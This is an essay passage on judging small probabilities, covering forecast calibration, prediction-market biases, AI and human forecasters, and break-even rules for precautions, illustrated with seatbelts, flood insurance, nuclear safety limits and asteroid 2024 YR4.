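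Mislabelled outcomes distort calibration tables and both scores. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1 percent and the record-keeper gets 1 percent of outcomes wrong. Almost all the mistakes will be events that didn't happen but were recorded as happening. The recorded rate is then 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1.1 percent, so a forecaster who correctly says 0.1 percent seems to be wrong by a factor of 11.

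An error rate of 1 percent is realistic. Paleka and colleagues cite rates of 1 to 5 percent for one automated method of settling questions. They also show that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1 percent of outcomes are wrong, a forecaster gets the best log score by never forecasting below about 2 percent. A low-probability bin contains few recorded events, so someone can check each one by hand.

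Even a proper score can reward dishonesty if only the winner gets a prize. Suppose a contest has 20 independent questions, each about an event with a 2 percent chance. There is a 67 percent chance that none of the events happens, in which case a contestant who wrote 0 every time beats one who honestly wrote 2 percent.

### Prices under ten cents

Prediction markets provide the large samples that individual forecasters can't. On Kalshi, an American exchange, a contract pays 1 dollar if an event happens, so people read a price of 5 cents as a 5 percent chance. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) compared 313,972 Kalshi prices with what happened. About a third of the prices were 10 cents or less. Events with higher prices happened more often, but buyers of the cheapest contracts lost over 60 percent of their money on average, which implies that those events happened less than half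 as often as the prices suggested.

Economists call this overpricing of unlikely winners the favorite-longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced it in a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Kalshi's prices in their data were whole numbers of cents, so no contract could cost less than 1 cent, even if the event had a 1 in 10,000 chance. This minimum probably adds to the bias at the lowest prices.

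The bias is less clear on Polymarket, a larger exchange. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 588 million trades there and got different results depending on how they combined purchases below 10 cents.

| Method | Average return | Win rate minus price |
|---|---|---|
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.24 points |
| All purchases pooled | −19.3% | −0.23 points |
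| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.20 points |

The methods differ because one event can have many contracts. A presidential election has one for each candidate, and only one candidate can win, so counting every contract separately gives a single election a lot of weight. The 19.3 percent loss is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 47 percent loss to an 8 percent gain.

Buyers in the first row lost money even though the events happened slightly more often than the prices implied, because a return is the error divided by the price. An error of a quarter of a percentage point hardly matters on a 9-cent contract, but it is a quarter of the price of a 1-cent contract. For someone who only wants to know how well prices work as probabilities, the last column is more relevant, and its errors are small and in both directions.

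The bias also varies by subject. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that cheap contracts on cryptocurrency and politics lost money, whether they averaged the contracts or pooled the purchases, but they found no clear bias in sports. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites research that found the reverse bias in some baseball and hockey betting. The correction depends on the exchange and the subject, so someone who sees a market price of 4 percent can't just halve it. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences in calibration.

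### Thirty-eight questions from the 2022 tournament

There is much less evidence about superforecasters' smallest probabilities. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) reports that superforecasters were over 30 percent more accurate than US intelligence analysts with classified information. But an overall figure like this mostly reflects questions with middling probabilities. A Brier score, for example, would barely change if every event they called 1 percent really had a 0.1 percent chance.

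The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a more direct but small test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

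That last result is not as bad as it sounds, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. As in the contest above, someone who answers 0 for all of them will usually score better than someone who gives the right small probabilities.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts had given it 8.6 percent.

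This result alone proves little, because a forecaster who gives 2.3 percent to each of 30 unrelated events has an even chance of seeing at least one of them happen. Still, the experts gave it 3.7 times the probability, so someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now favor the experts' by nearly 4 to 1.

However, forecasters also underestimated AI on three tests of language models. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI achieved.

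| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because faster progress in AI makes all of them more likely. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' would imply about 1 in 500. At the other extreme, the Olympiad result would guarantee the other three, so the superforecasters' chance of all four would be 2.3 percent, and four misses would be no stronger evidence than one. The real relationship is between these extremes, so the four misses are stronger evidence than one, and together they are good evidence that superforecasters expected AI to progress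 too slowly.

Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology, so reluctance to predict change doesn't explain all their errors. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. AI did solve one of these famous mathematical problems, which carry million-dollar prizes. Some experts the blog's author talked to think that all these misses are one correlated failure and that forecasts should improve after it. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates works badly for AI, though it works well elsewhere. The 2026 miss somewhat supports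 the second view, because those forecasters already knew about the earlier misses and still gave too low a probability.

### AI forecasters and rare events

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms and questions generated from data such as stock prices. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a live contest in which they competed against people.

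The superforecasters' forecasts in the ForecastBench comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how well superforecasters would do now. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, since forecasts by the older model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench beat the market prices they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. The 527 included the superforecaster median, so the result is a reason to doubt that the market questions measure independent judgment, whether people or AI systems answer them.

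Two 2025 studies tested the calibration of AI forecasts, but neither shows how well AI systems handle a 1 percent chance. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that language models were fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10 percent chance, and overconfident about events they rated as more likely. Grouping all forecasts below 10 percent together doesn't show whether the models can tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, every selected model was better calibrated than the market baseline on 1,367 Kalshi events, but 76 percent of those events were about sports.

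Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) came closest to testing forecasts of extreme outcomes in *Is Capability a Liability?* They gave as many as 30 language models the start of a series of numbers, such as daily infections in a simulated epidemic, and asked for a range of possible values for each later date. Each range consisted of five values, and the outcome should exceed the highest only 10 percent of the time.

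When growth accelerated and then the trend broke, more capable models made worse forecasts. In the simulated epidemics, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. When growth was steady before a similar break, it was +0.61. The more capable models extended the acceleration too far, which raised the highest values in their forecasts most. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but its middle estimate was still about seven million times too high.

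On worlds from a strategy game, the more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions graded with the Brier score but worse on the full range of long-term outcomes, so the usual scores didn't reveal the problem. Merrill and colleagues recommend scores that cover extreme outcomes. But their experiment tested the top 10 percent of outcomes rather than the top 1 percent, and stronger models have since replaced the ones they used.

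A better test wouldn't be hard to arrange, because an AI system can answer 3,000 questions far more cheaply than a panel of people can. ForecastBench has a suitable type of question, which Paleka and colleagues reproduce, about whether a country will have more than ten times its usual number of a certain kind of conflict event over 30 days. Scoring those questions separately, with the log score, would show more about how well a system forecasts rare events than the overall ranking does.

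### When the event may never happen

Asking more questions can't show whether forecasts of human extinction are calibrated, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. For lesser catastrophes, the answer may come too late to help. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to such risks, because feedback is slow and short-term questions that stand in for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Forecasters have some partial substitutes for this feedback.

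Early-warning questions are about events that would probably happen before the disaster. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the river will reach the top of its bank this year, a 14 percent chance of a flooded basement if it does, and a 0.25 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a flooded basement is then 0.2 × 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or 3 percent. Records from many years and rivers can test the 20 percent but not the 14 percent. For AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests watching for systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or that automate more than half of AI research.

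An early-warning question helps settle a disagreement only if the two sides give different answers to it. If one person puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent, but both expect AI to automate research by 2030, then whether it does won't help decide between them.

A second substitute is to test the same method on smaller or similar events. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests language models that estimate cybersecurity risks. It hides one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asks the models to estimate it from the other agents' results. The average calibration errors were 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, which is small for a success rate of 40 percent but larger than a risk of 1 percent. The models' stated ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the tasks.

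Better performance on easier cases can even predict worse performance on harder ones. Merrill and colleagues used American measles records from 1928 to 1962 and found that more capable models were better at forecasting cases two weeks ahead but worse at 20 weeks. Choosing a model by its two-week results would therefore tend to produce a worse 20-week forecast.

Forecasters can also check whether their probabilities are consistent with each other, without knowing any outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists consistency checks among the ways to evaluate AI forecasters. For example, the chance of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2050. Someone who puts the chance of a flood at 1 percent this year and 2 percent over ten years must expect the risk to fall sharply, since a constant 1 percent a year would give a 9.6 percent chance over ten years.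 A failed check proves that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, but they can pass every check and still be wrong.

### From short-run scores to long-run risks

In the tournament, the most accurate forecasters on short-run questions did not agree about long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100.

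This means that neither the worried participants nor the unworried ones can cite their record as support for their view. Short-run skill may still matter, because the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the scores may not have identified the better forecasters.

Even a clearly better score would show only that someone weighs evidence well when the answer arrives within a few years and similar cases exist. We still wouldn't know whether their 1 percent estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 should be 0.1 or 10 percent.

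More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. A yes would be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', but a no would be only about 1.1 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast (99 percent against 91). Neither answer would show how likely such an AI is to cause a catastrophe.

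## Deciding when a small probability justifies protection

Someone who can't tell whether a catastrophe has a 0.1 percent or a 10 percent chance of happening may still know enough to decide whether to take a precaution. The decision depends on whether the probability is above a threshold, and for cheap protection against serious harm that threshold is often far below 0.1 percent.

### The break-even probability

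Suppose a harm would cost L and has probability p. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction e of the loss, either by making the harm less likely or by making it less severe. Without the precaution, the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, is pL. With the precaution, a person pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

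C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (eL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. In the earlier example, the flood barrier was worth buying for households with more than a 6 percent chance of flooding. That would be the threshold if the barrier cost 540 dollars a year and prevented 90 percent of a 10,000-dollar loss, since 540 / (0.9 × 10,000) = 0.06. For a household with 100,000 dollars' worth of musical instruments in the basement, the same barrier is worth buying if the chance of flooding is above 0.6 percent.

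Under the formula, protection can be worthwhile even when p is below 10 percent. The owner of the instruments can be confident that the basement will stay dry this year and still be right to buy the barrier.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) turns the effect of L into a rule of thumb that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He would like the rule to be as familiar as "correlation is not causation". The rule works well for choosing which risks to look into, but deciding whether to take a particular precaution also requires C and e. If nobody knows how to prevent a disaster, e is close to zero, and the break-even probability can exceed 100 percent even when the loss is enormous. The next section covers the problems with applying the formula to enormous losses that have minuscule probabilities.

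The formula assumes that the precaution is the same burden whether or not the harm was coming, but Höltgen's walker minded carrying an umbrella only on dry days. If a false alarm causes a loss of F and a miss causes a loss of M, acting is better when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M). With F = 1 and M = 3, the threshold is 25 percent, as in the umbrella example.

Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital, doctors should admit anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1 percent. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A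 court that took his ratio literally would convict only when the probability of guilt was above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

### Is a seatbelt worth five seconds?

Official US figures exist for everything in the seatbelt calculation except the time it takes to buckle and unbuckle, which is about five seconds.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Deaths of people in passenger cars, 2024 | 1.05 per 100 million vehicle miles |
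| People per vehicle | 1.52 |
| Average trip | 12.3 miles |
| Cut in the risk of death from wearing a belt | 45% |
| Value of a statistical life, 2024 | $13.7 million |
| Value of an hour of a traveler's time | $21.80 |

NHTSA provides the death rate and the estimate of how well seat belts work in the front seat of a car. The trip length is calculated from the AAA Foundation's figures of 30.1 miles and 2.44 trips a day for the average driver. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) gives the value of time and the number of people per vehicle.

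The value of a statistical life comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), and the department adjusts it each year for changes in prices and real incomes. It summarizes what people will pay to reduce small risks and isn't a price for any particular person's life. A value of 13.7 million dollars means that a typical person would pay about 137 dollars to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying.

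A person's risk of dying on an average trip is

(1.05 / 100,000,000) × 12.3 / 1.52 ≈ 0.000000085

or about 1 in 12 million. Five seconds of time is worth 3 cents, so the break-even probability is

0.03 / (0.45 × 13,700,000) ≈ 0.000000005

or about 1 in 200 million. The real risk is about 17 times the break-even probability. Put another way, the belt provides about 53 cents' worth of protection per trip for 3 cents' worth of time.

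The death rate is an average over people with and without belts, but p should be the risk to this person without one. For someone who normally wears a belt, these are nearly equal. About 91 percent of people in front seats wear belts, but they account for about 52 percent of the deaths, so their risk is about 0.57 times the average. Since a belt multiplies the risk of death by 0.55, taking it off would raise their risk to 0.57 / 0.55, or 1.04 times the average.

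On the same figures, unbelted people are more than nine times as likely to die as belted ones. The belt explains only a factor of 1.8, so people who don't wear belts probably also have more crashes, or worse ones. But the ninefold ratio is probably too high, because the roadside count covers only front seats in daylight, and people go without belts more often in the back and perhaps at night.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the type of vehicle or the year. In SUVs, pickups and vans, the death rate is lower than in cars, at 0.63 per 100 million miles, but belts work better, cutting the risk of death by 60 percent. The real risk in these vehicles is about 14 times the break-even probability. Road deaths of all kinds fell from 1.19 to 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).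 If the risk to people in cars fell by the same proportion, the ratio for cars would fall from 17 to 16.

The decision is closer on short trips. The US Department of Energy's *On-Road Passenger Trips Over 75 Miles* (2024) reports that 73 percent of trips are 10 miles or less. On a one-mile trip, the average rate gives a risk of about 1 in 145 million, only slightly above the break-even probability. But the calculation counts only deaths, and belts also halve the risk of moderate to critical injury in a car. Discomfort adds to the cost for some people, but it would have to be worth about 50 cents on an average trip to make a belt not worth wearing.

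### One trip or 40,000

In 1978, when few American motorists wore seat belts, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that the probability of a crash on any one trip was too low to worry people. They estimated the chance per person per trip at about 1 in 3.5 million for a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 for a disabling injury. Each safe trip also rewards drivers who leave the belt off, because they save some effort and lose nothing.

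The same risks add up over a lifetime. At 800 trips a year for 50 years, a person makes 40,000 trips, with about a 1 percent chance of dying and a 33 percent chance of at least one disabling injury. Slovic and colleagues tested whether seeing the lifetime risks would change people's minds in a study of 79 people, mostly students. They gave one group the probabilities per trip and the other the probabilities over 40,000 trips.

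| | Per trip | Over 40,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to change their seatbelt use | 10% (4 of 41) | 39% (all expected to wear belts more) |
| Favored a law requiring belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

The study doesn't show that the longer period alone caused the difference, because each group also read an argument. The first group read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", and the second group read that it was "quite important". The results also cover only what people intended to do, and Slovic and colleagues warned that years of safe trips might weaken those intentions.

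The break-even rule gives the same answer for one trip as for a lifetime of trips, because the cost of buckling up adds up along with the risk. At today's death rate, 40,000 trips carry about a 0.34 percent chance of dying. Buckling up for all of them takes about 1,200 dollars' worth of time, which makes the lifetime break-even probability 0.02 percent. The risk is still 17 times the break-even. Considering the longer period helps only because a third of a percent is easier to take seriously than 1 in 12 million.

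Slovic and colleagues thought that strictly enforced laws or air bags might be the only way to protect most motorists. Every state except New Hampshire now requires adults to wear seat belts. According to NHTSA, 91.9 percent of people in front seats wore them in 2025 in states where police can stop a car solely because someone is unbelted, compared with 88.7 percent in the other states. Other differences between the states may explain some of this small gap.

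### Treating a small risk as zero

People neglect insurance in a similar way. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people ran an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Every policy cost 500 dollars and every hazard had an expected loss of 495 dollars, but the rarer hazards did more damage.

| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Share who insured |
|---|---|---|
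| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

Players insured least often against the largest loss, even though they would have lost the farm. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people don't want to worry about unlikely hazards, and that they see insurance as an investment and like policies likely to pay out.

The economist Howard Kunreuther, who led surveys of homeowners in flood and earthquake areas, explained such choices with a threshold. People first ask whether an event is likely enough to worry about. If they decide it isn't, they treat its probability as zero and never compare the premium with the loss. This would explain why subsidies covering 90 percent of the premium failed to get Americans to buy flood insurance in the 1970s, since people who are sure there won't be a flood see no reason to buy even a cheap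 policy.

Homeowners who do buy flood insurance often give it up. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) found that people typically kept a policy for only two to four years, less time than they usually stayed in the house.

Not everyone treats a small probability as zero. *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports a laboratory experiment in which people bid for insurance against losses. When the loss was unlikely, the bids fell into two groups, one at or near zero and the other far above the expected loss. The average bid can therefore look sensible even though almost nobody bid close to it. Slovic and colleagues also point out that some unlikely hazards, such as nuclear accidents, frighten people a great deal. They attribute this to news coverage, which focuses more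 on breakdowns than on normal operation.

Whether people overreact or underreact to a risk depends partly on how they learn about it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked students to choose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Thirty-six percent of the students who read a description of the odds took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who had to learn the odds by sampling each option as often as they liked before choosing.

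The students who sampled usually tried the two options only about 15 times in total. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss, because 0.9^7 is 0.48. Hertwig and colleagues also found that people relied more on their latest draws than earlier ones. Each group had only about 25 students per choice, but other problems in the experiment showed the same pattern.

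Similarly, a home with a 3 percent yearly risk of flooding has a 74 percent chance of staying dry for ten years. A homeowner who relies only on their own experience will probably conclude that a flood barrier is a waste of money, and neighbors who have also stayed dry will agree.

### Losses a household can't absorb

The break-even rule treats a 250,000-dollar loss as 100 times as bad as a 2,500-dollar loss. For most households, the larger loss is more than 100 times as bad, because they could lose their home. Buying insurance can therefore be sensible even though insurers must charge more than the expected loss to cover their costs.

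Economists often model this by assuming that each halving of a person's wealth is equally bad, so that wealth counts by its logarithm. Suppose a household owns 300,000 dollars in total and has a 1 percent chance of losing 250,000. The expected loss is 2,500 dollars, but the household should be willing to pay up to x for full insurance, where

ln(300,000 − x) = 0.99 × ln(300,000) + 0.01 × ln(50,000)

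This gives about 5,300 dollars, more than twice the expected loss. If the policy costs 2,500 dollars, the break-even probability falls from 1 percent to about 0.47 percent.

For small losses, the same calculation gives almost the same answer as the simple rule. The household should pay up to $30.15 to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $3,000, only 15 cents more than the expected loss. Insuring a house is therefore a much better use of money than insuring a phone, although most players in the farm experiment did the reverse.

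### When waiting is worth more than acting

The rule compares acting now with never acting. Often there is a third option, which is to find out more first.

Suppose a homeowner knows only that the average risk in the district is 5 percent, which was Ada's forecast for every house in the calibration example. The barrier breaks even at 6 percent, so the homeowner shouldn't buy it. But Ben could tell them whether the risk on their street is 1 percent or 9 percent, which are equally likely. If it is 9 percent, the barrier costs 540 dollars and prevents 810 dollars of expected loss, a gain of 270 dollars. The chance of this is 50 percent, so Ben's information is worth up to 135 dollars for the first year.

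Information is worth nothing if no answer could change the decision. If the barrier cost 50 dollars, the homeowner should buy it whether the probability is 1 or 9 percent, and needn't pay to find out which. The same is true of a seatbelt, since wearing one would still make sense after any realistic drop in crash rates.

Waiting can be the better choice even when the probability is already above the break-even point. Suppose a permanent drain costs 5,000 dollars, can't be resold, and would prevent 90 percent of flood losses over the next 15 years. At a 5 percent yearly risk, it prevents 6,750 dollars of expected loss, so building it now has an expected gain of 1,750 dollars. But suppose a free survey will reveal the street's risk in a year, with a 50 percent chance that the risk is 9 percent. If the homeowner waits and builds only in that case, the drain has an expected gain of 6,340 dollars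 over the remaining 14 years. Given the 50 percent chance of building, waiting has an expected gain of 3,170 dollars, almost twice that of building now.

A small probability of harm more easily justifies a precaution when the harm can't be undone but the precaution can. The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s planned launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals for its booster rockets, warned that the cold could make the seals fail. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, then gave in to pressure from NASA. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven of its crew. If NASA had delayed, it could still have launched the shuttle on a warmer day.

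Managers and engineers also disagreed about the risk of catastrophic failure. Price notes that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the accident put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Halving the risk was therefore worth 1,000 times as much by the engineers' estimate as by the managers' figure. Someone who had given the engineers even a 10 percent chance of being right would have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, which is about 100 times the managers' figure.

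### Risks to people who didn't choose them

A driver who doesn't wear a seat belt mostly endangers themselves, but the owner of a chemical plant collects the profits while the neighbors bear part of the risk. The plant can be worth running when everyone's gains and losses are added up, even if a few households face a serious danger they never agreed to. Safety regulators therefore often limit the risk to any one person, however large the benefits to others.

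Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published the best-known set of limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Yearly risk of death for one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity should stop, except in unusual circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in 1 million | The operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
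| Below 1 in 1 million | Usually no further action |

Workers are allowed to face ten times as much risk as the public because they know about the danger and are paid for the work. HSE also considers it intolerable for the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people to exceed 1 in 5,000 per year, even if no individual's risk is above the limit.

In the middle band, HSE doesn't let operators stop at the break-even point. They have to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If k is how many times the benefit the cost may reach, the rule becomes

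p > C / (k × eL)

At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested a k of up to 3 for risks to workers, and from 2 to 10 for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk was. With a k of 3, the break-even probability for the flood barrier would fall from 6 percent to 2 percent. A homeowner with a 3 percent risk could reasonably do without the barrier, but a landlord held to this standard would have to buy it for a tenant at the same risk.

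The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets probability goals for damage to reactors as well as for harm to people. It aims for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core suffers serious damage. If each of the country's roughly 95 reactors were exactly at that level, the chance of core damage at one or more of them would be about 1 percent a year. Most such accidents shouldn't kill anyone outside the plant, because the containment building is designed to hold in the radiation. For people living nearby, the commission aims to keep the risk of accidental death from a reactor to no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents.

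Based on NHTSA's figures for 2024, the average American's risk of dying in a traffic crash is about 1 in 8,700 per year, slightly above HSE's limit for the public. People may accept this risk because they themselves benefit from driving and feel in control, or because they rarely think about it. A limit on industrial risk is partly a judgment about fairness, so it can't serve as a general figure for how much danger is acceptable.

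Price suggests 1 in 10 million as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. He takes the figure from aviation, where there are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. The comparison needs a unit, because the aviation figure is per flight, while the AI figure could apply to each new system, each year or the whole future of the technology. The bound also concerns only how much risk is acceptable, so it doesn't help anyone estimate how large the risk from AI is.

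### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, and soon calculated that it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. They estimated from its brightness that it was 40 to 90 meters across, large enough to devastate a city. Space agencies had already agreed on what to do at different probabilities.

| Step | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
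| The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group starts planning possible missions | Above 1% | Over 50 m | Up to 50 years |
| Governments start planning on the ground, for example for evacuation | Above 10% | Over 20 m | Up to 20 years |

Planning a space mission requires a lower probability than planning an evacuation because a mission can take many years to design, build and fly. Waiting for certainty could make the mission impossible. Governments can plan an evacuation much later and still finish in time.

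The chance of impact passed 1 percent in late January 2025, and the network issued its warning on January 29, when the chance was 1.3 percent. Astronomers then arranged more observations, including time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure the asteroid's size. The size mattered because estimates ranged from below the 50-meter threshold for mission planning to well above it. The warning didn't commit anyone to a mission, and when the planning group met in Vienna in early February, it decided to keep monitoring the asteroid rather than recommend one.

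NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent, or about 1 in 32, on February 18. The European Space Agency's peak was 2.8 percent. By February 24, NASA's figure had fallen to 0.004 percent, because new observations had ruled out almost all the paths that would hit Earth.

The estimate rose to 3.1 percent because astronomers had narrowed down where the asteroid might be, not because the danger was growing. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the encounter form a line 100 Earth-widths long, with the Earth somewhere on it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1 percent. Better observations shorten the line, and if it shrinks to 32 Earth-widths with the Earth still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 percent. Usually, a later observation leaves the Earth off the line and the chance drops to nearly zero. If astronomers had expected the estimate to keep rising on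 average, they should have given a higher one already.

The break-even rule may also explain why nobody rushed to launch a spacecraft. Suppose a mission would cost 1 billion dollars and have an 80 percent chance of deflecting the asteroid. With a 3.1 percent chance of impact, the mission would be worth the money only if an impact would do more than about 40 billion dollars of damage (1 billion / (0.031 × 0.8)). At 13.7 million dollars per life, that equals about 2,900 deaths. A direct hit on a city could be far worse, but most of the possible impact points were in oceans or thinly populated areas, and governments would have had years to evacuate the rest.

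More observations cost very little by comparison and could remove most of the uncertainty within weeks. But they had to be made soon, because the asteroid was moving away, and after the spring of 2025 telescopes would lose sight of it until 2028, only four years before the possible impact. If the chance had still been 3 percent at that point, space agencies would have faced a much harder choice between starting an expensive mission that would probably be unnecessary and waiting until it might be too late.

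Observations from the Webb telescope later put the asteroid's diameter at about 60 meters. As the risk to the Earth disappeared, the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon rose, reaching 4.3 percent by June 2025. That was higher than the peak probability of an Earth impact, but it caused less alarm because the potential loss, L, was much smaller.

### Matching the precaution to the probability

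The agencies' steps for asteroids follow a pattern that also works for other risks. Suppose a flood in the next ten years would cost a river town $1 billion, and the town is considering five precautions. The costs and effects are invented, and the break-even probabilities are calculated from them.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Break-even | Can the town undo it? | Evidence to get first |
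|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River gauge and text-message warnings | $100,000 | 10% | 0.1% | Yes | None |
| Evacuation plan and drills | $1 million | 20% | 0.5% | Yes | A map of the streets at risk |
| Movable flood barriers | $10 million | 50% | 2% | Partly, by reselling them | Records from similar rivers |
| Permanent levee | $60 million | 75% | 8% | No | Two independent flood models |
| Moving the riverside district | $400 million | 100% | 40% | No | The same, and residents' agreement |

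Each break-even figure assumes that the town takes only that precaution. If it takes the first three and each prevents its stated share of the remaining loss, only 36 percent of the original loss is left. The 60-million-dollar levee would then protect against a loss of 360 million dollars rather than 1 billion, so its break-even probability would rise from 8 to 22 percent. Cheap precautions are therefore worth taking partly because they can make expensive ones unnecessary.

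Suppose the town's engineers put the chance of a flood at 3 percent but wouldn't be surprised by 1 or 6. The gauge and the evacuation plan are worth their cost anywhere in that range, so the town should go ahead with both without waiting for a better estimate. Once these cheaper steps are in place, the levee isn't worth building at any of those figures. Only the decision about the movable barriers depends on the estimate, because with the gauge and plan in place, the barriers break even at 2.8 percent. The town should spend its research money on that decision.

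## Recognising when an argument from a small probability fails

The river town couldn't lose more than it owned, so none of its break-even probabilities was below 0.1 percent. But when a harm has no upper limit, someone can make a precaution look worthwhile at any probability above zero by assuming a large enough L, because the break-even probability is C / (eL).

Yudkowsky (2007) named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people unless he is given five dollars. That number is too large to write out. Even the much smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than 7 trillion levels high. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by any small probability a person could write down still gives an unimaginable number of expected deaths.

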